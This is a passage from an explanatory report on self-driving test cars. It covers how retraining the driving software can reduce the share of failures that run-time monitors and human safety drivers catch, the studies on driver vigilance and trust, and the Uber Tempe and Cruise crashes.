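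Some researchers now build this dependence into their measurements. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's "safety gain" by comparing a system with and without the monitor, and its "residual hazard" by comparing the monitored system with an ideal one. Both scores apply only to a particular combination of system and monitor, so a developer that retrains the system has to measure them again.

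### From a simulated brake to a safety driver

A lidar brake does not get bored, become distracted or come to trust the car, so the fall in coverage came entirely from a change in the failures. That effect is difficult to isolate in an experiment with people. But people may miss different failures than a lidar brake does. The brake reacts to objects that the car is about to hit, while a safety driver can see a red light or guess that a child is about to run into the road. The experiment supports the general claim that coverage depends on the mix of failures, but it can't show which failures people miss.

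The simulation also leaves out the central step of the repair loop, in which engineers learn mainly from what the supervisor caught. Terrosi and colleagues did not use the monitor's alerts in training, so the training did not target the failures that the monitor could stop. The monitor's coverage fell anyway, and targeting those failures might well make it fall further, but this experiment did not measure that.

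Ordinary release checks would have caught some of the trouble. C3 drove worse than C2 at every traffic level even without the monitor, so a developer that tested the driving software alone would probably have rejected it. C5 is more worrying because it drove better than C2 at all four levels and would have passed the same test easily. Only a test of the controller and monitor together would have shown that the car as a whole had not become safer.

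The car was also extremely bad at driving. In default traffic, C5 with the monitor crashed once every 8 km, or 2.5 times an hour at an average of 20 km/h. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) states that matching an average human driver in Germany would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. Terrosi and colleagues stopped training early partly to have plenty of crashes to count. A car that hits something every few kilometres probably fails in cruder ways than one that has driven thousands of kilometres without trouble, and nobody knows whether coverage would fall more or less later in development.

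Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to any real vehicle. They call the experiment a "proof of existence" and write that it doesn't show whether such "nasty surprises" are common or rare. They conclude that a safety case cannot simply assume that better driving software makes the supervised car safer, so developers should test the controller and monitor together after every change. The conclusion is sound because one good counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption.

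### Later work and the question of training on alerts

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment by late 2026, although research on the subject continues. In an April keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) listed main-and-checker systems among the open challenges for self-driving cars. Popov also cited an unpublished paper, written with Strigini and a third researcher, on estimating how well run-time error detection works.

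The talk also showed how much the risk of an accident can depend on the monitor. In one model, Popov represented an imperfect safety monitor by giving the car a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each time it correctly perceived a hazard. Over about 9,000 hours of driving, the chance of at least one accident was roughly 0.8. The model takes the monitor's reliability as a fixed input, so if retraining changed that reliability, someone would have to measure the new value and enter it.

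*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studies monitors that become outdated. Its monitor, a "shield", overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. In simulation, making the vehicle heavier or weakening its brakes without updating the shield led to collisions. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated them, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. This problem is simpler than the one Terrosi and colleagues found, because engineers could directly correct the shield's outdated assumptions about braking. When the controller's behavior changes instead, there may be no single number in the monitor to correct.

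*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions from signals inside the driving software. Its developers improve it over several rounds, each time choosing new simulated scenarios based on how the current version performed and using the results to update it. Such a monitor could in principle keep up with a changing controller if its developers repeated this process after each controller update. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. It lets the monitor use the machine-learning system's own outputs, which designers usually forbid, and derives conditions under which this is still safe. This ties the monitor more closely to the controller, so retraining the controller would also change the monitor's inputs.

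Terrosi and colleagues left open whether coverage would fall further if developers trained the controller on the monitor's alerts, a question that bears directly on road testing. There is good reason to think it would, because alerts point to failures the monitor can detect, and the crashes it misses produce no alerts to learn from. Researchers already train controllers this way. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) repairs neural controllers using extra training data from a monitor's warnings, and the controllers improved significantly as a result. Answering the question would require training two copies of the same controller, one on the alerts and one on all of its crashes, and then measuring the same monitor's coverage of each.

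## Why some driving failures are hard for a person to catch

To stop a hazardous behaviour, a safety driver has to see the danger, realise that the car won't deal with it, decide to take over, and act in time. Because all four steps must succeed, a driver who completes each one 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, stops only about 81% of hazardous behaviours.

Experiments in which people were watching the road are the best tests of whether some errors are harder to catch than others, because inattention makes every error harder to catch. Nearly all of these experiments tested ordinary motorists, students or car-company staff rather than trained safety drivers.

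### Seeing the danger

Suppose a test car drives at night towards a parked van, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. Until the pedestrian appears, the van is the only sign of danger the safety driver can see.

To measure how much this matters, Wang, He and colleagues (*From Awareness to Intent*, 2026) put 48 motorists in a driving simulator and gave each six *silent failures*, in which the automation does not respond to a hazard and gives no warning. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something like a parked car or an advertising board hid the hazard at first.

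Drivers failed to take over in about 15% of the events. The odds of a takeover were about nine times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones, after adjusting for the lighting, the display in the car and the drivers' own ratings of the situation. Every driver faced both kinds of hazard, so differences in alertness between drivers can't explain the gap. The odds were also about 15 times as high by day as at night, but that comparison is between two groups of 24 people.

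The drivers probably did worse than these figures suggest. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, and the takeover counted as a success however late it came. On average, drivers intervened 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car has to start braking hard about one second before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time, so some of the takeovers counted as successes might have ended in a crash.

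Darkness does more harm if it also makes the car's cameras less reliable, because the car then makes most of its mistakes when the driver sees least. Popov and Strigini described the same covariance for software checkers.

### Realising that the car will not respond

Seeing a hazard rarely tells the safety driver whether to intervene, because the car handles most hazards by itself. A car that has failed to detect a stopped lorry drives the same way as one that has detected it, until it should slow down. Even then, the braking only seems late, and the driver has to work out whether the car will brake at all.

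A safety driver can have very little time to recognise that the car is not braking. By this report's own calculation, a car that travels at 50 km/h and brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², has to start braking 32 metres before an obstacle. A driver who needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² has to start reacting 28 metres before it. The car covers the distance between those points in about 0.3 seconds, which is all the time the driver has to notice the failure.

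For a speed *v*, a car that normally brakes at *a*, and a driver who brakes at *b* after a reaction time *t*,

time to recognise the failure = (v/2) × (1/a − 1/b) − t

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Car should start braking at | Driver must start reacting at | Time to recognise the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 32 m | 28 m | 0.3 s |
| Driver reacts in 0.7 s | 32 m | 24 m | 0.6 s |
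| Driver reacts in 1.5 s | 32 m | 35 m | −0.2 s |
| Car normally brakes at 2 m/s² | 48 m | 28 m | 1.5 s |
| Speed is 30 km/h | 12 m | 13 m | −0.2 s |
| Speed is 100 km/h | 129 m | 83 m | 1.6 s |

Drivers brake after about 0.7 seconds when they expect to have to, and after 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when something surprises them, according to a German review of 160 sources summarised in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023). These times include some of the time it takes to recognise the hazard, so they only roughly separate recognising from reacting.

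A negative number means that a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has waited too long to stop. Surprisingly, this happens at 30 km/h but not at 100 km/h. Comfortable braking takes up so much more road at high speed that its absence shows earlier. (The low-speed crash is also much milder, at a little under 20 km/h if the driver reacts the moment the car should have braked.)

The driver can avoid the problem by braking before the car is due to, but will then often take over from a car that would have stopped. A developer can help by making the car brake earlier and more gently. Braking at 2 m/s² gives the driver 1.5 seconds instead of 0.3.

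A display of what the car has detected could help even more, because the driver could notice an unmarked lorry before the car was due to brake. Two seconds' notice would extend the 0.3 seconds to 2.3, provided the driver spotted the missing mark. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by projecting graphics onto the driver's view of the road. One version drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew its planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third did both. Drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher with the boxes, whereas the planned path mainly raised their trust in the car. Showing both produced the most trust but less awareness than the boxes alone, which makes it a worse choice for safety drivers, who need to watch for the car's mistakes.

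Displays are a sensible idea, but the evidence for them is weak so far. None had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A benefit appeared only in an analysis that linked displays to awareness and awareness to takeovers, and drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had gone.

People can also see an obstacle, have time to avoid it and still hit it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. On a test track, each supervised a car that followed another almost faultlessly at about 70 km/h for half an hour. The lead car then swerved around a garbage bag or an inflatable car when the test car was about three seconds from reaching it. By the arithmetic above, a driver with a one-second reaction time could brake to a stop with about 0.6 seconds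 to spare, or steer around the object.

The test car braked by itself in the first of three experiments but not in the other two, where 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an object on the road. Sixty of those 76 had half an hour of training, which covered the fact that the car could not detect such objects, and 16 of the 60 still crashed. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not help: 9 of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who could let go.

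Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they realised too late that they needed to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one of them recalled. Across the two experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers were watching but wrongly predicted what the car would do. That fits the five untrained drivers who crashed, all of whom kept their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. It fits the trained drivers less well, because 38% of those who crashed glanced away during that time, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Some drivers may also have felt safe because they were on a test track, and two of the untrained ones said they deliberately chose not to intervene. Misplaced trust could therefore have a smaller effect on a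 real road than the 28% figure implies, but it is hard to explain all of these crashes without misplaced trust.

Some limitations are also too obscure for a driver to anticipate. Koopman gives the example of a car that can read vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones. A driver who has watched it stop at every vertical light has no particular reason to expect it to miss a horizontal one.

Without a warning, a driver has to work out that the car needs help. In Correa-Julian's 2025 experiment, which UC Davis describes in *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, the chance of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. But the 72 participants were using simulated Level 3 automation, which does not require the driver to watch constantly, so a warning mattered more to them than it would to a safety driver.

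A missing alert seems to matter less to people who are already watching the road. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) tested 64 motorists in a simulator, where they followed other vehicles at 65 mph until the one ahead braked or revealed a stalled car. Only half of the motorists received an alert. The typical reaction was slower without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues call this a "best case scenario" because they had told everyone to stay focused and keep their hands on the wheel. Their analysis also left out the 11 drives, out of 256, that ended in a crash. If the lack of an alert caused more of those crashes, the comparison would miss its most important effect.

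### Deciding to take over

Some misbehaviour looks like ordinary driving. A test car may pass a stopped school bus smoothly, at a moderate speed, with no child in sight. The safety driver has to remember the rule against passing, notice that it applies and decide that breaking it is serious enough to take over. Koopman points out that a response requiring thought, unlike a reflex, can easily take tens of seconds, and by then the car is well past the bus.

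In the simulator experiment *Under pressure*, only six drivers took over when the car silently stopped using its turn signals, compared with nine after a more explicit failure. That difference is small enough to be chance. The drivers were also doing a word search, so some may not have noticed the missing signals. Others may have noticed but reasonably chosen not to take over, since a missing signal often endangers nobody.

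Drivers also hesitate when the danger is obvious. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, 10 of the 30 drivers felt an urge to brake or steer but had not acted on it by the time the car braked by itself. In the second, the car slowly drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers never corrected the drift.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), another simulator study, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when they supervised automation than when they drove by hand. Most of them had anticipated hazards in manual driving. Unlike a driver, a supervisor has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to deal with the hazard and an unnecessary takeover can cause trouble.

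### Acting in time

A driver will almost certainly notice a sudden swerve and has little to decide, but the car may hit something before the driver can correct it. Koopman writes that even a professional will at some point struggle with sudden swerves, dramatic acceleration or very abrupt braking, and argues that such errors are design defects that no supervisor should have to catch.

Paula and colleagues recreated two failures of this kind for 32 people in a simulator. In one, the car could not steer sharply enough for a tight bend and ran wide into the oncoming lane, as a Volkswagen and a Tesla had done in the researchers' own road tests. None of the participants kept the car in its lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. The other failure was "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no reason and, on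 a real road, could be hit from behind. To override it, the driver has to press the accelerator during the emergency stop, which goes against instinct. Twenty-five of the 32 failed to do so, although the researchers had explained the system to half of the group beforehand.

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW had 20 motorists supervise a car on highways around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, once with a warning and once without. Every motorist regained control. Their reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and were longer without the warning.

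The contrast comes partly from how each team defined success. Several of the cars in Phoenix crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which Paula and colleagues would have counted as a failure. Witt and colleagues considered it harmless because there was room on the shoulder, and they triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was nearby. A reaction they counted as a catch could therefore end in a head-on collision on another road.

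Slow drifts are easier to survive but harder to notice, as Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend while it developed steering errors of 28 different severities. For each extra second before the car would leave the road, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond, so they still had more time left with gentle errors than with sharp ones.

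They also did well, leaving the road in only 0.25% of trials. But each person did 192 short trials on an empty road at 18 mph, and every trial included a fault. Mole and colleagues used the results to predict what would happen if a car stopped steering on a typical British bend. The car would reach the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds on a rural road or 2.7 seconds on a motorway. If surprise delayed drivers by one more second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of these failures.

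A car can also resist the driver's correction. In a simulator study by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people supervised a car that steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other, the automation yielded when the driver steered. Some people reported feeling less in control when the car resisted their inputs. The study measured how much control people felt they had, not how often they avoided the motorcyclist.

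The failures in these experiments range from some that nearly everyone caught to one that nobody caught, so some failures are clearly harder to catch than others. But researchers chose these failures because they were interesting to study, and a real car's failures may be mostly easy to catch or mostly hard.

### What training might change

None of these experiments measured how well trained safety drivers catch failures. In the BMW study, safety drivers were the backup. AVSC (2019), an industry consortium, published a best practice for selecting, training and periodically re-evaluating safety drivers. A safety driver who knows the car's weak spots should be surprised less often. In the timing example, cutting the reaction time from 1.5 to 0.7 seconds leaves the driver 0.6 seconds to recognise the failure instead of none.

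That advantage is probably greater for some failures than for others. Drivers can prepare for a fault that engineers have told them about, such as the radar that often missed low objects, but not for one that nobody knows exists. Training may therefore help drivers catch the easy failures but help much less with the hard ones, which would increase the differences that cause the coverage effect. No experiment seems to have tested this.

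The only measurement of reaction times among companies' own test drivers is old. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed Californian disengagement records and found that drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control, with similar results across companies. That is fast enough to catch many of the failures described here, but the average leaves out failures that drivers never noticed, so it makes them look better at catching failures than they are.

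## Why safety drivers catch less as failures become rarer

If a test car averages 25 mph and needs help once every 1,000 miles, its safety driver goes about 40 hours between failures. After a week without having to step in, the driver may have stopped expecting to, and may miss a failure they would have caught easily in the car's first days on the road. Drivers then catch a smaller share of failures because they expect them less, even if the remaining failures are no harder to catch than the ones engineers have fixed.

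Koopman cites research from about 1950 showing that even trained operators have trouble paying attention to boring tasks. People who supervise automation that rarely fails come to trust it too much, react more slowly when it does fail, and may get out of practice at the task they are supposed to take over.

### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its safety driver as one system. The rate of uncaught failures is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver does not handle. Better software lowers the car's failure rate but may raise the share that the driver does not handle. They divide a test car's development into five regions.

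| Region | How often the car fails | What happens to supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Often and dangerously | The car is not ready for public roads, and the driver should end the test |
| 2 | Moderately often | The driver stays attentive because another failure is probably minutes away; the main risks are a botched response and fatigue |
| 3 | Infrequently | The driver loses focus and responds late or wrongly, while the car still fails often enough to be dangerous |
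| 4 | Very infrequently, and it detects most of its own failures | Even a fairly disengaged driver can cope, if the car gives enough warning |
| 5 | Almost never | The driver is there in case "almost never" turns out to be wrong, and nobody knows how to judge how well that works |

Region 3 is the "valley of degraded supervision". Koopman and Osyk conclude that supervision has to become stricter as a car moves from region 2 to region 3, with more effort to keep drivers vigilant and more continual training. It would be natural for a developer to do the opposite because the car is improving. The need for stricter supervision eases only when the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver.

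One hypothetical curve shows drivers who supervise relatively well, and another shows drivers who supervise relatively badly. On the lower curve, the test car is more dangerous than a conventional car for a period. The idea is plausible, but neither curve contains measurements from a test fleet.

This report's own hypothetical example shows how such a valley could arise. Over a fixed distance, a car produces 10 hazardous behaviours and its alert driver stops 95% of them, so 0.5 get through on average. Engineers then cut the number of hazardous behaviours to 4, but the driver relaxes and stops only 80% of them, so 0.8 get through, 60% more than before. Further repairs cut the number to 0.5. The driver now stops only half of them, but just 0.25 get through.

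Uncaught behaviours increase when the missed share grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. When failures fell from 10 to 4, a factor of 2.5, the missed share quadrupled from 5% to 20%, so uncaught behaviours increased. When failures fell from 4 to 0.5, a factor of 8, the missed share grew only 2.5 times, so uncaught behaviours decreased. If drivers pay less attention when the car fails less often, repairs can raise the crash rate even when they introduce no new faults.

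### How inattention adds to the effect of repairs

Both causes can act on the same car. In the worked example of the repair loop, the repairs left 9 easy behaviours and 10 hard ones per 100,000 miles, and coverage fell from 0.905 to 0.713 although the driver stayed equally alert. If the driver also stops paying attention a fifth of the time and catches nothing during those lapses, coverage falls to 0.57, and crashes with the driver on board rise from 0.545 to 0.82 per 100,000 miles. That increase cancels about two-thirds of the improvement from the repairs. Lapses 30% of the time would cancel all of it.

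A developer could separate the causes by giving the same failures to a fresh, alert driver. In this example, coverage would rise from 0.57 to 0.713. That rise measures the effect of lost attention, and the remaining gap to 0.905 comes from the harder mix of failures. Swapping drivers would restore coverage to 0.905 if attention were the only cause, and would leave it at 0.57 if the mix were the only cause.

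The comparison between fresh and tired drivers would have to take place in a simulator or on a test track, where researchers can also record the failures that drivers miss. The fresh drivers would have to be rested and not yet have learned that the car rarely fails, because a rested driver who has learned this might do no better than a tired one.

### What experiments on attention have found

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. They have studied it since Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off, according to the summary in *Underload on the Road*.

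*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether this happens to people watching for hazards from a simulated automated car. By the end of the drive, people spotted 30% fewer hazards than at the start and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up experiment, drivers' response to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). These figures compare the start of a drive with its end, so they don't show what happens when a car's failures become rarer from one month to the next.

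Research on rare targets comes closer to that question. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later studies that found the same "low-prevalence effect" in baggage screening and medical images. *Safety in numbers* (Beanland, Lenné and Underwood, 2014) found the effect in a driving simulator, where people who had to report every bus and motorcycle were slower to detect whichever was rare.

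In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), participants watched third-of-a-second clips of dashboard-camera footage, taken from just before the filming driver reacted, and pressed a key to say whether there was a hazard. In one session half of the clips contained a hazard, and in another only 4% did. People missed hazards more than twice as often when hazards were rare. The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, and it grew when hazards appeared in only 1% of clips. Telling people about the effect beforehand did not help.

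Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data using danger ratings from another 48 drivers. With feedback on every answer, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

In percentage points, though, rarity raised the miss rate more for milder hazards. In the experiment that let people correct their answers, the rate rose by 37 points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 6 points for the most dangerous quarter. People also missed mild hazards more often to begin with. If the same is true in test cars, the two causes of falling coverage reinforce each other, because repairs leave behind the subtler failures and rarity increases misses most for those failures.

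Judging these clips differs from a safety driver's job. The participants were judging hazards, which safety drivers still see every day. In a test car, only the hazards that the car fails to handle become rare. Such failures are far rarer than one clip in a hundred, which could make the effect larger on the road. A lack of feedback could make it smaller. Rarity raised the level of danger at which people were as likely as not to report a hazard. On a scale from 0 to 1, that level rose by 0.30 when they got feedback and by only 0.13 when they got none. Safety drivers rarely hear about their harmless misses, so the smaller figure may be the better guide.

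Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to Kosovicheva and colleagues, people see as well as before but become more reluctant to call something a hazard. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The cause matters for test fleets because reluctant drivers need different help from drivers whose minds wander.

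### Reaction times in California's test cars

The closest thing to field evidence is the early Californian data that Dixit and colleagues analysed. They expected drivers to trust the cars more, and so react more slowly, as a company's cars covered more miles. Reaction times did rise with cumulative mileage, but the correlations were very weak, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google. Mileage therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in reaction times at Mercedes-Benz and 2.6% at Google.

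Both correlations are statistically significant, so something probably changed, but not necessarily trust. The companies may have hired new drivers or moved to different roads, or the failures themselves may have changed. Timing also started when the car alerted the driver, so these times don't measure how quickly drivers noticed failures that came without an alert, where a loss of attention should do the most harm.

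Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers chose to take over more often in months when the cars gave up control more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this to how much drivers trusted the cars. A simpler explanation is that both numbers drop when the software gets better.

This record is hard to extend to today's much better cars because California required companies to state reaction times only in the early versions of its annual reports (*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, 2019).

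### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it switched, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though its operators routinely encountered them and its training course covered them.

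About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

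Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the brake's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

All of this left the operator as the last defence. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

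The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The safety driver clearly missed this failure because of lost attention.

It is harder to say whether the rarity of failures caused the operator's inattention. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and cited research showing that people detect failures less well when automation seldom fails. She had completed that route 73 times with the automation on. But the car had disengaged and handed her control only 19 minutes before the crash, so she had a recent reminder that it was fallible. That handover came with an alert, which may have led her to expect, wrongly, that an alert would sound whenever she needed to take over. She may also have watched television because the job was dull, regardless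 of how often the car failed.

Uber's management made the lapse more likely and harder to discover. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and had the driver do it, which allowed the company to run more cars. Drivers now had another reason to look away from the road, and no colleague beside them who might object to the phone.

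Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. They still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

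### Keeping safety drivers alert

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The old policy allowed ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half. The NTSB wrote that the second person and the camera "begin to address" the failings in oversight. That judgement is sensible, but it doesn't measure how many failures the drivers caught.

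*Driver monitoring* would very likely have helped in Tempe. The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven times for at least three seconds. Getting a driver's eyes back on the road may be enough for the most obvious dangers. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of various lengths before showing them a road scene. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead.

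But an eye-tracking camera won't flag a driver who is looking at the road while their mind wanders. If Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, such drivers account for many of the misses. The camera also wouldn't have flagged the untrained Volvo employees who drove into an obstacle on the test track with their eyes on the road.

*Shorter shifts* reduce fatigue but may do less to maintain vigilance. If most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes, a break after two hours is far too late to prevent it, and so is a break after one hour, the typical stretch among the Chinese safety drivers. Two drivers who swapped seats every 15 minutes might stay more vigilant, if a short rest restores attention.

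*A second person* would cut missed failures from 20% to 4% if each person missed 20% and their lapses were independent. Their lapses may not be independent, because both people sit through the same uneventful drive, and a low object that is hard for one to see is hard for the other. When Uber originally used two operators, the second also spent part of the time looking at a laptop.

The evidence from other kinds of searching is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and six failed, including having two people search together. Results from breast screening are more encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with "catch trials", extra cases containing a target that researchers insert to make targets less rare. The catch trials did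 not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Only one of the seven remedies worked. Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find the rare ones afterwards. A developer could imitate this with regular sessions on a test track where the car fails every few minutes and an instructor tells the driver about each miss. No one seems to have tested whether the benefit would last through a long shift on public roads. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* names two more options in its title, but false feedback is a poor choice for safety drivers, who need an accurate idea of how their car behaves.

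The bursts also led people to raise more false alarms. A safety driver who did the same would take over more often when the car was about to do the right thing.

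## What is never recorded because the driver takes over

When the safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Suppose a delivery lorry blocks the lane, and a test car starts to pull around it into the path of an oncoming bus. The safety driver brakes and steers back. Engineers now know that the car pulls out when it shouldn't, and they may fix that. They don't know how it would have responded to the bus once it had pulled out. If it would have kept going, that second fault is still in the software.

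Failures that drivers miss are a different problem, because they did happen and the developer may have recorded them. In the case of the bus, the driver took over before the car could fail. A more alert driver misses fewer failures but also takes over sooner, which leaves more events unfinished. In the model of the repair loop, the second fault has an *r* close to zero as long as a good driver is on board, and *r* rises when the driver leaves. Developers therefore can't learn anything about this fault from the coverage they measure during testing.

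Fixing the first fault helps, because a car that stays behind the lorry will seldom meet the bus head-on. But it still could, for example if the bus swerves around a cyclist.

Drivers also keep the self-driving system from handling some situations. If a driver switches to manual before passing a school at closing time, the record shows only an uneventful disengagement.

### The human filter pitfall

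*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) describes a similar gap in data from vehicles that people operate and calls it the "human filter pitfall". Kane, Black and Koopman's example, on the blog that also carries *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, is a hypothetical automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. If people habitually slow down for such curves, years of crash data may show no sign of the problem. An automated car that takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow could then crash because of it.

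Tests based on crash statistics have the same pitfall. The statistics cover situations that people find difficult, so a car could handle all of them and still fail often in ordinary situations that people manage easily.

Only part of this carries over to supervised tests. In a test car, the automation chooses the speed, so a car that took curves too fast would do so during testing, and the weak brake might show up. The safety driver can filter events only by taking over or by leaving the automation off. But drivers take over when they see danger, so the few seconds they remove from the record are often the most important.

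Applying the pitfall to takeovers is an inference, but Kane and colleagues come close to it when they compare a backup system to training wheels. For self-driving cars, the backup is often a safety driver, and developers argue that enough safe driving with one justifies removing the driver. This argument fails if the car will then face substantially different conditions. Removing the driver is itself such a change, because the car then has to finish every event that a driver would have cut short.

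They also warn about interlocks, devices that stop a machine from doing something dangerous. If nobody reports how often an interlock activates, the machine looks as if it would be safe without it, and removing it can be deadly. Self-driving car developers are better off because they record safety drivers' takeovers, but they still have to work out what each one prevented.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody on board. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

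The engineering firm Exponent explained the second movement in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. To locate an impact, the car's software checked where it had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the impact, little more than the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the car's lidars, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but this supposed side collision triggered a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place.

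The software never recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Exponent found no broken hardware or software malfunction that could have contributed, so the weakness was in the design.

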